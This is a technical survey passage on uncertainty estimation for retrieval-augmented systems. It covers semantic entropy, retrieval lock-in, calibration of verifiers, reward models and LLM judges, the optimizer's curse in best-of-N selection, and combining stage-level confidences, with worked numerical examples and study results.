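Semantic entropy is still a standard baseline, but no longer a strong one for systems that retrieve. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* compared several scores computed from ten samples per question, on five systems and three datasets. Semantic entropy with token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.575, which the paper attributes to overreliance on those probabilities. Counting the clusters reached 0.679 and self-consistency 0.743, so most of the useful information was in the agreement between answers. In Julka's study, the counting version had AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.70 on two datasets. Cluster shares are useful for more than ranking, and TRAQ, a conformal method for RAG, uses them to score candidate answers.

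### What one set of passages hides

In the running example, samples drawn with only passage A in the prompt can at most confirm the generator's 0.95 probability for "1987". However many are drawn, they give no information about the 0.3 chance that passage B is the one that settles the question.

Information theory makes the gap exact. Let *Y* be the meaning of the answer and *D* the retrieved passages. For a question *q*,

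$$H(Y \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[H(Y \mid q, D)\bigr] + I(Y; D \mid q)$$

The first term on the right is the answer's average entropy once the passages are fixed. The second term, the mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on which passages were retrieved. The table applies this decomposition to the example, counting the few answers other than 1987 and 1991 as a single answer.

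| Quantity | Answer probabilities | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Given passage A | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Given passage B | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Average within passages | 0.7 × 0.29 + 0.3 × 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Total, over both passages | 0.695, 0.27, 0.035 | 1.04 |
| Between passages | 1.04 − 0.34 | 0.70 |

Sampling from A alone therefore shows only 0.29 of the 1.04 bits. Five samples drawn from A are all "1987" with probability 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77%. If the system instead drew a new passage for each sample, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, all five would be "1987" only 16% of the time.

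According to Julka, if the most likely set of passages has probability *α*, sampling from that set alone misstates the probability of any answer by at most 1 − *α*. In the example, this bound is 0.3, and the actual error for "1987" is 0.95 − 0.695 = 0.255.

Rerunning the whole pipeline for each sample captures uncertainty about retrieval only if the retrieved passages can change between runs. The mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of *D*, which is 0.88 bits here. An ordinary retriever returns the same top passages every time it receives the same question, so its output has no entropy, and a complete rerun measures the same thing as sampling from the generator alone. To detect the 0.70 bits, a system has to draw passages according to calibrated probabilities, as in the sampling scheme of Finkel and colleagues, or vary the search in some other way. Even then, if the retriever gives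 a wrong passage a probability of 0.99, there will be almost no mutual information to measure.

### How retrieved text lowers measured uncertainty

If samples reflect only what remains uncertain given the passages, an estimator's value depends on how those passages affect the generator. Soudani and colleagues set out five conditions, which they call axioms, for how uncertainty should change when a system adds passages to a prompt. They compare the model's answers with and without retrieval, and assume that the passages are accurate and do not contradict one another.

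The table lists the axioms with average results for Llama2-chat 7B on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The passages in the first four rows come from BM25, and those in the last row are deliberately irrelevant. The final column gives a similarity-based score, a continuous version of the number of different meanings among the samples.

| Answer after retrieval | Passages | Uncertainty should | Semantic entropy | Number of meanings |
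|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Support it | Fall | 3.78 → 3.21 | 1.95 → 1.17 |
| Unchanged | Contradict it | Rise | 4.16 → 3.55 | 2.45 → 1.34 |
| Changed | Support the new answer and contradict the old | Fall | 4.89 → 3.02 | 4.13 → 1.14 |
| Changed | Support the old answer and contradict the new | Rise | 4.15 → 3.55 | 2.59 → 1.45 |
| Unchanged | Unrelated | Stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 | 2.27 → 2.22 |

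The study tested seven estimators: entropy over the sampled strings, semantic entropy, a variant of each that gives more weight to the tokens that matter for meaning, and three scores based on similarity between answers. On PopQA, all seven fell on average in both situations where they should have risen, although not every fall was statistically significant. Irrelevant passages gave mixed results, and with Llama2 no estimator stayed level on all three datasets (PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA).

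Two of the axioms are based on the premise that a wrong answer always has higher uncertainty than a right one, which even a perfectly calibrated estimator would violate on some questions. Averages are therefore a fairer test than individual cases. The main test also classed a case as "contradict" when the model's answer was wrong, without checking the passage itself, so some of those passages must have been merely unhelpful. The runs that used passages chosen for relevance are more convincing. When Llama2 had such a passage and still moved from a right answer to a wrong one, its semantic entropy fell from 4.83 to 3.69.

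Averaged over all questions, the number of meanings among the sampled answers fell even when the retrieved document was irrelevant. For Llama2 on PopQA, it fell from 4.25 without retrieval to 2.28 with an irrelevant document and 1.17 with a relevant one. For Mistral-7B, it fell from 4.18 to 1.08 with either kind of document. Ten refusals count as ten agreeing answers, which may explain part of the Mistral result. When irrelevant text left Llama2's answer unchanged, the number of meanings stayed about the same and semantic entropy rose. The overall fall with irrelevant text must therefore come from questions where the text changed the answer. Soudani and colleagues chose these small, old models to match the original papers on the estimators, and the effects may differ in size for current models.

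Their correction multiplies the uncertainty by a factor that depends on three scores between 0 and 1: how far the two answers agree (*E*), how well the passages support the old answer (*R*<sub>1</sub>) and how well they support the new one (*R*<sub>2</sub>). With the weights that worked best for two of the three support checkers they tried,

$$U_{\text{corrected}} = \bigl(1.20 - 0.05\,E - 0.05\,R_1 - 0.90\,R_2\bigr)\,U$$

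If an answer is unchanged, its uncertainty falls to a fifth of its original value with full support and rises by 15% with no support. In tests with Llama2, a small fact-checking model called MiniCheck checked the support, and a dense retriever supplied the passages. The AUROC of Llama2's semantic entropy rose from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions, from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA.

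*R*<sub>2</sub> carries nearly all the weight, so most of the gain probably comes from adding a check of the answer against the passages, which is a different signal from disagreement. Soudani and colleagues instead take the gain as evidence that satisfying the axioms improves an estimator. But raising 3.55 by 15% gives 4.08, which is still below the 4.16 that the model had without retrieval, so the factor is too small to repair the typical violation. The share of cases in which semantic entropy rose as it should for an unchanged wrong answer improved from 36% to 50% on TriviaQA, but it went from 34% to 33% on Natural Questions and stayed at 32% on PopQA.

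### Disturbing the search

R²C, the method for systems that alternate retrieval with reasoning, instead makes the samples vary more. At each step, the language model writes a thought and a search query, then reads the results. Although the model controls how often it searches, R²C is directly relevant to the hand-off from retriever to generator.

The system first answers the question normally. R²C then picks a random step on the path to that answer, disturbs it, and lets the system continue from there to a new answer. It has three ways of doing so:

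- Query paraphrasing rewrites the search query and keeps the reasoning. It tests whether the answer depends on the exact words of the search.
- Critical rethinking inserts a thought that treats the documents found so far as unhelpful or misleading, followed by a new query.
- Answer validation always applies to the last step. The model summarises the documents, checks whether they support the answer and whether the answer fits the question, and starts searching again if the check fails.

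After ten such runs, the confidence is the share of new answers that match the original. This is the self-consistency formula applied to different samples.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* tested this with five systems built on Qwen-2.5-7B, using 500 questions from each of PopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Questions in the last two datasets require several facts to answer. The table compares the method with three others that also measure agreement but produce their samples differently.

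| Method | How it gets another answer | Different documents retrieved per question | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RrrC | Keeps the retrieved documents and regenerates what follows | 5.8 | 0.706 |
| Self-consistency | Starts again from the question | 15.4 | 0.743 |
| ReaC | Cuts the path at a random step and continues | 16.4 | 0.765 |
| R²C | Disturbs a random step and continues | 24.7 | 0.820 |

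As the entropy decomposition would predict, the method that holds the documents fixed is the weakest, and AUROC rises with the variety of documents. The best method outside the table, asking the model how likely its own answer is to be true, had an average AUROC of 0.767. R²C also had the highest average with two other generators, Gemma2-9B (0.809) and GPT-4o-mini (0.835).

The comparison does not prove that document variety is the cause, because R²C differs from the other methods in more than its searches. Its answer validation action also checks the evidence, and with the Self-Ask system this action alone did better than the full mixture of actions. Self-Ask on MuSiQue is also a counterexample, since the method with fixed documents reached 0.813 there, against 0.758 for R²C.

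Each disturbed run takes about as much computation as a partial or complete new answer, including its own searches. The paper reports that three runs, producing about 700 tokens, match what the other methods achieve with ten runs and about 1,700 tokens. Those figures count only generated tokens, not the additional documents that R²C retrieves and the model has to read. The runs are independent, so a system can run them in parallel with little added delay.

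As with other raw scores, a system must calibrate the share of sampled answers that agree against recorded outcomes before reporting it as a probability. Critical rethinking casts doubt on the documents even when they are good, so the level of agreement depends on how strong the disturbances are.

### Retrieval lock-in

Some errors recur each time a search is repeated. Julka gives the example of a question about which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an Egyptian monument. The right answer is Seti I, but the retriever kept returning evidence about Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby, and all five samples gave his name. Julka calls this retrieval-state lock-in: the samples agree because they all rely on the same defective result. The defect may be a coherent set of wrong evidence, as here, or an empty result, after which the model answers from memory.

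The study ran GPT-4o-mini with an ordinary dense retriever and with one that used a knowledge graph, a network of entities and relations extracted from the documents. The second retriever looked up the question's entities in the graph and fell back on dense search when that failed. The model answered each question five times, with a new retrieval each time. A silent error is a wrong answer where all five samples fall into one cluster and their embeddings show no measurable spread. The table gives the share of wrong answers that were silent errors. Overlap is the average similarity between the sets of text chunks retrieved for different samples, where 1 means identical.

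| Dataset | Dense: silent errors | Dense: overlap | Graph: silent errors | Graph: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe) | 84% of 25 | 1.00 | 67% of 27 | 0.99 |
| RealMedQA (clinical) | 9% of 11 | 0.95 | 8% of 12 | 0.56 |
| HotpotQA | 59% of 78 | 0.90 | 46% of 94 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA, shared corpus | 45% of 58 | 0.83 | 18% of 73 | 0.52 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 79% of 61 | 0.84 | 55% of 76 | 0.80 |
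| MuSiQue | 51% of 47 | 0.90 | 42% of 57 | 0.68 |
| All | 59% of 280 | – | 42% of 339 | – |

On every dataset, the retriever whose results varied less also had the larger share of silent errors. No formula for disagreement can detect these errors, because the sampled answers all agree. Drawing more samples does not help much either. With twenty samples per question, 68% of the errors on a smaller set of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions with dense retrieval were still silent.

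Some of these are not cases of lock-in, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer despite good evidence, and a benchmark's reference answer can be disputable. Julka therefore treats the rates as an upper bound. They come from one small model and at most 250 questions per dataset. GPT-4o-mini also judged which answers were right, and a second judge, Llama-3.3-70B, agreed with it on 92–99% of the free-text answers.

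The study also tested two signals that do not depend on disagreement. One uses an NLI model to check whether the retrieved chunks entail or contradict the answer. The other, which applies only to the graph retriever, checks whether a path in the graph connects the question's entities to the answer's entity. In the Osireion case, the chunks contradicted the answer, so the first check gave the maximum warning. The graph check indicated a fairly low risk because the wrong pharaoh was easy to reach in the graph.

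Of the 141 silent errors with the graph retriever, 134 raised at least one of these warnings, but that count overstates how well the warnings identify errors. The graph check flagged 127 of them, counting cases where it found no entity to test. Counted the same way, it flagged at least 65% of all 1,117 answers, right and wrong. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it was worse than chance at ranking errors above correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.38. The evidence check flagged 67 of the silent errors, but its AUROC was only 0.50 on RealMedQA and 0.57 on the shared HotpotQA corpus. On RealMedQA, 74% of answers got the neutral score because no chunk entailed or contradicted them.

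Empty results are easier to catch, because a system can simply record whether the search returned anything. In a stress test, Julka switched off the graph retriever's fallbacks. On RealMedQA, the AUROC of the embedding-based disagreement score fell from 0.81 to 0.23, meaning wrong answers now varied less than right ones. All 48 silent errors followed an empty retrieval. The evidence check still had an AUROC of 0.72, but mostly because it gives an empty result the neutral score, which ranks as riskier than a supported answer. When there were chunks to check, its AUROC was 0.56. Julka also randomised the selection of chunks enough to cut their overlap from 0.67 to 0.29, but the number of silent errors stayed the same.

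Asking the model for the probability that its answer was right worked well in that stress test (AUROC 0.89), but was no better than chance on 2WikiMultiHopQA with the normal graph retriever (AUROC 0.49). In the 2WikiMultiHopQA test, most of the silent errors with a recorded route occurred with wrong evidence rather than no evidence.

Since no signal was reliable alone, Julka tried accepting an answer only if the samples agreed closely, the chunks did not contradict it and the graph supported it. This rule accepted 7.7% of the answers, and 91.9% of those were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers. When the same number of answers were accepted by low disagreement alone, 81.4% were right. More than half of the answers the rule accepted came from RealMedQA, where 95% of answers were right anyway and where Julka had tuned the graph check. On the other datasets, 31 of the 38 accepted answers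 were right. The rule would also have accepted one wrong answer to a question about the Baltic Cup football tournament. The samples agreed on it, and it had the best possible score on both the evidence and the graph because the retrieved text supported it and the wrong entity was reachable in the graph.

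## Scores from verifiers and reward models

Checking an answer can be easier than finding one, so many pipelines have a verifier check the draft before it reaches the writer. In the running example, the meaning of a verifier score of 0.9 for "1987" depends on the kind of verifier.

| Verifier | Output | What the output estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Program, such as a unit test for code | Pass or fail | Whether the answer meets the tested condition |
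| Classifier trained on answers labelled right or wrong | 0 to 1 | The chance that the answer is right, for questions and answers like those in training |
| Process reward model | 0 to 1 for each step of a solution | Usually the chance that a solution continued from this step ends in a right answer |
| Preference reward model | Any number | How strongly people would prefer this answer to another answer to the same question |
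| Language model asked to judge | A verdict, a grade or a stated percentage | Whatever the prompt asks for |

Even a plain pass is not yet a probability. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail verifier by two rates: *τ*, the share of right answers it accepts, and *f*, the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a share *p* of the drafts are right, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,\tau}{p\,\tau + (1-p)\,f}$$

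With *τ* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.1, a pass from the verifier raises the probability that "1987" is correct from 0.695 to 0.96. On a type of question where only 20% of drafts are right, a pass raises the probability to only 0.70. The calculation also assumes that the verifier is no more likely to accept this mistake than any other, but in the running example it is much more likely to accept it.

### Preference scores

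Developers train a preference reward model on pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the answer that someone preferred. The usual model of such choices, Bradley-Terry, gives each answer *y* to a question *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*) and assumes that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If "1987" scores 4 and "1991" scores 2, the predicted chance that a person prefers "1987" is 88%. Scores of 104 and 102 give the same prediction because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, only the difference between scores matters. Training therefore leaves an arbitrary constant in each question's scores, as the contrastive loss does for retrievers.

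The 88% is the predicted chance that a person would choose the answer 1987 over the other answer, not the chance that 1987 is right. Both answers may be wrong, and people may choose for reasons other than correctness, such as a confident tone.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that uses such as routing need a separate calibration layer to turn the reward into a probability. A logistic fit to recorded outcomes could provide one, but differences in the constants between questions would distort it. Suppose a right answer always scores 2 points more than a wrong one to the same question, and the wrong answers score 0 on one question and 5 on another. The wrong answer to the second question then outscores the right answer to the first. Subtracting the average score of a question's candidates removes the constant, but it also removes any sign that all the candidates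 are bad. Another option is to train on comparisons between answers to different questions, which would fix the constants relative to each other. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason against such comparisons, although its argument for them concerns label quality rather than calibration.

### Process reward models

A process reward model's score is meant to be a probability. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested how closely the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the best small process reward models, match the true chance of success. Six language models wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. After each step, the model that wrote the solution completed it repeatedly, and Park and colleagues took the share of correct completions as the true chance of success. The table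 gives the ECE before and after their proposed correction. MATH500 resembles the reward model's training data, while AIME consists of harder competition problems.

| Generator | MATH500: before, after | AIME: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28, 0.09 | 0.24, 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24, 0.15 | 0.28, 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.16, 0.14 | 0.40, 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.10, 0.09 | 0.35, 0.10 |
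| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.13, 0.09 | 0.48, 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.11, 0.09 | 0.51, 0.07 |

Most of the error is overestimation. Park and colleagues say that it is worse for weaker generators and harder problems. Weaker generators do have larger errors on MATH500, but on AIME the largest errors belong to the two DeepSeek models, which are among the stronger generators. This may be because their mistakes are harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired fifteen generators with fifteen verifiers, found that weak generators make surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves, that make their answers easier to reject.

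The correction replaces the reward model's output layer with one that predicts quantiles of the chance of success, fitted on 500 training questions. Its ECE for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is near-perfect, but that model solves under 1% of the problems, so a constant prediction near zero would also have a tiny ECE. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which rescale the score without using the text, typically failed on AIME.

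Overestimation does real damage once a system uses the score as a number. Park and colleagues let the score decide how many solutions to sample. If each solution is right with probability *p*, a 99% chance of at least one right solution requires

$$n \geq \frac{\log 0.01}{\log(1-p)}$$

One sample is enough only if *p* is at least 0.99. With the uncorrected score, the rule drew barely more than one sample per MATH500 question, out of a maximum of 64, so the score must have been 0.99 or higher for nearly every question before the generator had written any steps. Llama-3.2-1B solved 23% of the questions this way, the same as without a verifier. It solved 48% when the verifier chose among 64 samples. With the corrected score, it solved 46% and used 64% of the samples.

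Part of the problem is that the chance of success depends on who finishes the solution. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a score *r* accordingly. If *q*<sub>1</sub> is the success probability of the model that generated the training data, and *q*<sub>2</sub> that of the model in use,

$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

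Suppose the model that labeled the reward model's training data would succeed from a certain step 80% of the time, the deployed model would succeed 50% of the time, and the reward model scores the step 0.82. The score is within 0.02 of the success rate the reward model was trained to predict, but it overstates the deployed model's chances by 0.32. Developers often label the training data with a strong model and deploy a weaker one, so the labeling model's success rate tends to be higher than the deployed model's.

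To counter both errors, Qiao and colleagues combine several reward predictions, giving more weight to lower predictions and to those that proved reliable on held-out data. On four benchmarks of questions about images, this reduced the average ECE from 0.257 to 0.186. When the verifier chose among sixteen answers, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%. BetaPRM, the method of *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), predicts both a success probability and how reliable that estimate is. In Qiao and colleagues' ECE test, it scored 0.286, worse than the standard model, though they were testing a rival to their own method. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, estimate the whole distribution of the success probability. They report better calibration than Park and colleagues' method, but only for reward models that already rank solutions reliably.

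### Language models as judges

Judges are often overconfident too. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) gave fourteen models the 350 answer pairs of JudgeBench, each with one right answer and one subtly wrong one, and asked for a choice and a confidence. The two most accurate judges, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, chose correctly 77% of the time and had an ECE of about 12 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 was correct 64% of the time, with an ECE of 18 points. GPT-4o was correct 50% of the time, with an ECE of 39 points. Its ECE was even higher when its confidence was measured by the agreement among ten repeated verdicts (47 points) or by token probabilities (45 points).

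Some of these errors may be inflated. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was 20%, but guessing between two answers should give 50%, so the scoring probably counted other outcomes as wrong too, such as ties or verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. Any such rule lowers accuracy without lowering the stated confidence. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the better judges in the study had smaller errors.

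A judge's bias can also differ from one generator to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), Mistral Large judged answers to the mathematics questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 were almost equally accurate, with 73.5% and 73.8% of their answers right, but the judge accepted 82.2% of Qwen's answers and 77.6% of Gemma's. A correction learned on one generator's answers would be wrong by several points for the other's.

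### What choosing the best score does

Systems often use verifiers to choose among several drafts. In best-of-*N*, the generator produces *N* drafts and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This selection changes what the score means, even if the verifier is unbiased.

Suppose that eight drafts each have a 0.5 chance of being right, and that the verifier scores each one as 0.5 plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each score is correct on average, but the highest of the eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations too high. If the pipeline picks the highest-scoring draft, that draft's score will average about 0.64. The average would be 0.56 with two drafts and 0.71 with 32, but in every case the chosen draft has only a 0.5 chance of being right.

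Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that, for decisions in general, someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest illustration, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, so eight equally good drafts are an extreme case. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction* to the paper replaces some of the simulated figures but upholds the finding that disappointment shrinks.

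*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for less extreme ones, derived for choosing among proposed changes to an AI system. If the measurements are fresh, the best-measured of *K* candidates overstates its true value on average by

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured scores, *κ<sub>K</sub>* is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws (1.42 for eight), and *h*² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. In the example, *h*² is zero. If the drafts' true chances of being right also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.1, *h*² would be 0.5, and the winner would score about 0.70 and be right about 60% of the time.

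Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what was known beforehand. For a verifier, the equivalent is a calibration curve fitted on unselected drafts. In the first example, that curve would map every score to 0.5, which would remove the problem. This is often not enough for real questions, because they differ in difficulty.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones, and that half the questions are easy and half are hard.

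| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a draft is right | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a draft passes | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Chance that a passing draft is right | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Chance that at least one of eight drafts passes | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With one draft per question, 90% of the passing drafts are right, so a system can report a calibrated 0.9 for each pass. If the generator instead writes eight drafts and the system picks a passing one at random, most hard questions produce at least one pass, and their share of the reported answers rises from 18% to 44%. As a result, only 77% of the answers reported at 0.9 are right.

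*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of answers that a nine-billion-parameter verifier scored at 80–90%. These answers were right 92% of the time when the verifier scored answers one by one, but only 78% of the time when they were the highest-scoring of 32 candidates.

Differences in question difficulty also explain why small verifier errors lower accuracy so much. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) sampled 32 answers per question on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from a model with about a billion parameters. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, and selecting from the 32 with a perfect verifier raised accuracy to 77.2%. Flipping 10% of the verifier's verdicts at random lowered this to 53.1%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%. If every question had the same 20.9% chance of being answered correctly, Bayes'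 rule would give 70% accuracy at the 10% error rate. Actual accuracy was lower because nearly all the answers that pass on hard questions are wrong. Selecting answers by format alone did no better than choosing at random.

A developer can correct this by fitting the calibration on selected answers. The developer runs the complete procedure on past questions, including the choice among eight drafts, records each winner's score and whether it was right, and fits the curve to those pairs. In the example, a pass would then map to 0.77. Zhuang and colleagues use a version that accounts for the selection and routing rules, and report gaps between confidence and accuracy of at most 2.7 points across 184 settings. The method needs more labelled questions than ordinary calibration, because each set of eight drafts yields only one winner to fit on. It also needs a new fit whenever the number of drafts,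 the generator or the verifier changes.

Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, show when this step is necessary. Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *S* the score, and *A* = 1 if the answer survives selection. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y-S \mid A=1, S] = \mathbb{E}[Y-S \mid S] + \frac{\text{Cov}(Y-S,\, A \mid S)}{P(A=1 \mid S)}$$

The first term on the right is zero for a calibrated score. The second is zero only if, among answers with the same score, survival is unrelated to being right. Selection by score alone is safe only if survival depends on just the answer's own score and chance. Somani and colleagues count all selection by score alone as safe, including keeping the top few, but in best-of-*N* survival also depends on the other drafts, whose scores indicate how hard the question is. A passing draft for an easy question competes with five or six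 others, whereas one for a hard question is often the only one. Passing drafts for hard questions are therefore more likely to be selected, even though they are less reliable.

The evidence comes from an advertising system, where the score estimates whether an advertisement is relevant to a search. In both test regions, the score's ECE was below 2 percentage points at the model's output but about 8 points after a filtering stage, although the model had not changed. Fitting a curve to about 500,000 labelled examples that passed the filter reduced the ECE to 3.1 points in one region and 2.3 in the other. Recalibrating at the model's output could not have achieved this, because the error there was already small.

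### Errors shared with the generator

In the running example, the verifier reads the same passage A as the generator, so it accepts "1987" whether or not A is the right passage. For this draft, *τ* and *f* are therefore both close to 1, and Bayes' rule leaves the probability at 0.695, compared with the 0.96 calculated from rates measured on ordinary mistakes. The verifier may detect misreadings of A very well, but the main risk here is that A is the wrong passage, and the verdict provides no evidence about that.

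A verifier that relies on its own knowledge may share the generator's misconceptions. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks without retrieval. They measured a verifier's gain as the accuracy of the answers it accepted minus the accuracy of all answers. For recent reasoning models, the gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked those of another model in the same family, and largest across families. Among 108 cross-family pairs, the gain was smaller when the two models' solutions were more similar, and verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models that resembled them. Gains were also smaller for factual questions than for mathematics and logic puzzles, because checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it.

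The relationship between verifier and generator may not explain all of this difference. A strong model checking its own answers faces a strong model's mistakes, while its cross-family average includes the cruder mistakes of weak models. A cleaner comparison would use only wrong answers and adjust separately for how lenient each verifier is and how convincing each generator's errors are. *Verification Mirage* (2026) sets up its test on medical images this way.

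In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, selecting answers with a verifier from a different model was 7.94 points more accurate on the TempCompass benchmark than taking the most common answer. But according to the same study, a verifier can beat the vote by solving the question better than the generator, without being good at selection. Weak verifiers chose answers by their position in the list rather than by what the video showed.

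Running more checks does not remove errors that the checks share. Suppose that 70% of drafts are right and that right drafts always pass. Of the wrong drafts, 20% contain a mistake that the verifier never detects, and the rest pass each check with probability 0.1. A single check therefore accepts 28% of wrong drafts. The table compares the true chance that a draft is right after it passes several checks with the chance calculated by treating the checks as independent.

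| Passes in a row | Treated as independent | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| 2 | 0.967 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 0.991 | 0.921 |

The true figure cannot exceed 0.921, however many checks the draft passes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind and proposes detecting it by running the verifier twice on the generator's own wrong answers. Independent checks would accept 28% of these answers each time, regardless of the first verdict. Here, 74% of the wrong answers that pass once pass again. When repeated verdicts are this closely linked, the paper recommends using the computation on a different model family or a different source of evidence. In the running example, only new evidence is certain to help, because a verifier from any family will find 1987 if it reads only passage A.

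## Combining the signals into one confidence for the final answer

A system may have a retrieval score, an agreement score and a verifier score for the same answer, but the user needs one number. Even a developer who knows only how often each stage does its job can put limits on that number. Suppose three stages each succeed on 90% of questions. The chance that at least one of them fails cannot exceed the sum of the three failure rates, 0.3, so all three succeed at least 70% of the time. They also cannot all succeed more often than the least reliable stage does, which is 90% of the time. For stages with success rates *p<sub>i</sub>*,

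$$\max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \sum_i (1-p_i)\Bigr) \;\le\; P(\text{all succeed}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

The lower limit applies if no two stages ever fail on the same question, and the upper limit if they always fail together. Independent failures give 0.9³, or 72.9%, which is close to the lower limit. If some questions are hard for every stage, failures tend to coincide and the true figure is higher. The range widens quickly with more stages: for ten stages at 90%, it runs from 0 to 90%. (The same limits govern the joint coverage of prediction sets.)

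The product of the rates can also be exact when the stages are not independent. If the developer measures the second stage only on questions where the first succeeded, and the third only on questions where the first two succeeded, the chain rule of probability gives P(all succeed) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9. A test that gives the generator the right passage approximates these conditions, though the questions on which a real retriever succeeds may be easier than those in the test.

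However, the final answer can be right even if a stage has failed, because a later stage can repair the error. If all three stages succeed on 72.9% of questions, and the system answers all of those and 11.8% of the rest correctly, it is right 76.1% of the time. The 11.8% is the rate at which Lewis and colleagues' system succeeded without a supporting document. If later stages repair enough errors, a pipeline can be right more often than its weakest stage succeeds.

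### Why separate calibration is not enough

Suppose a retriever gives a calibrated probability that its passages suffice, which is 0.95 for three quarters of questions and 0.35 for the rest. The generator is right 95% of the time when the passages suffice and 20% of the time otherwise. It has no signal that separates these cases, so it reports 0.80 for every answer. This confidence is also calibrated, since the passages suffice for 80% of questions and 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80.

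| | Three quarters of questions | Remaining quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever's probability that the passages suffice | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Generator's probability that the answer is right | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Product of the two | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Share of answers that are right | 0.91 | 0.46 |

Both stages are calibrated, but the product of their probabilities is 15 to 18 points too low. The generator's 0.80 already includes the effect of failed searches, so multiplying it by the retriever's probability counts those failures twice. Calibrating the generator only on questions with sufficient passages would raise its confidence to 0.95 and the products to 0.90 and 0.33. These products omit only the answers that the generator gets right without sufficient passages.

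No fixed formula works for every pipeline. A different generator, right 90% of the time with sufficient passages and 40% without, would also report a calibrated 0.80. The two stages would produce the same scores as before, but the shares of right answers would be 0.88 and 0.58. Choosing between 0.46 and 0.58 requires information about final answers.

### Weighting the steps

Some methods nevertheless use a formula chosen in advance. SAUP, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*, takes a weighted average of the uncertainty at each step. They designed it for agents that choose their own searches, but the formula needs only a list of *N* steps:

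$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_i U_i)^2}$$

At each step the model writes a thought and an action, such as a search query. *U<sub>i</sub>* is the entropy of the two texts, adjusted for their length. The weight *W<sub>i</sub>* is meant to be larger when the step has gone off course. SAUP estimates this from two distances. "Inquiry drift" is the distance between the original question and the record of the run so far, and "inference gap" is the mismatch between a step and the result it brings back. The simpler version adds the two distances to get the weight. The learned version feeds them to a hidden Markov model, which infers whether the run is on course, moderately off or far off.

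Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP with three models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o) on three question sets (HotpotQA, StrategyQA and MMLU). The table shows AUROC averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Normalised entropy of the final step | 0.626 |
| Plain mean over steps | 0.653 |
| Root mean square, equal weights | 0.668 |
| Larger weights for later steps | 0.687 |
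| Weights from the two distances | 0.726 |
| Learned weights | 0.735 |

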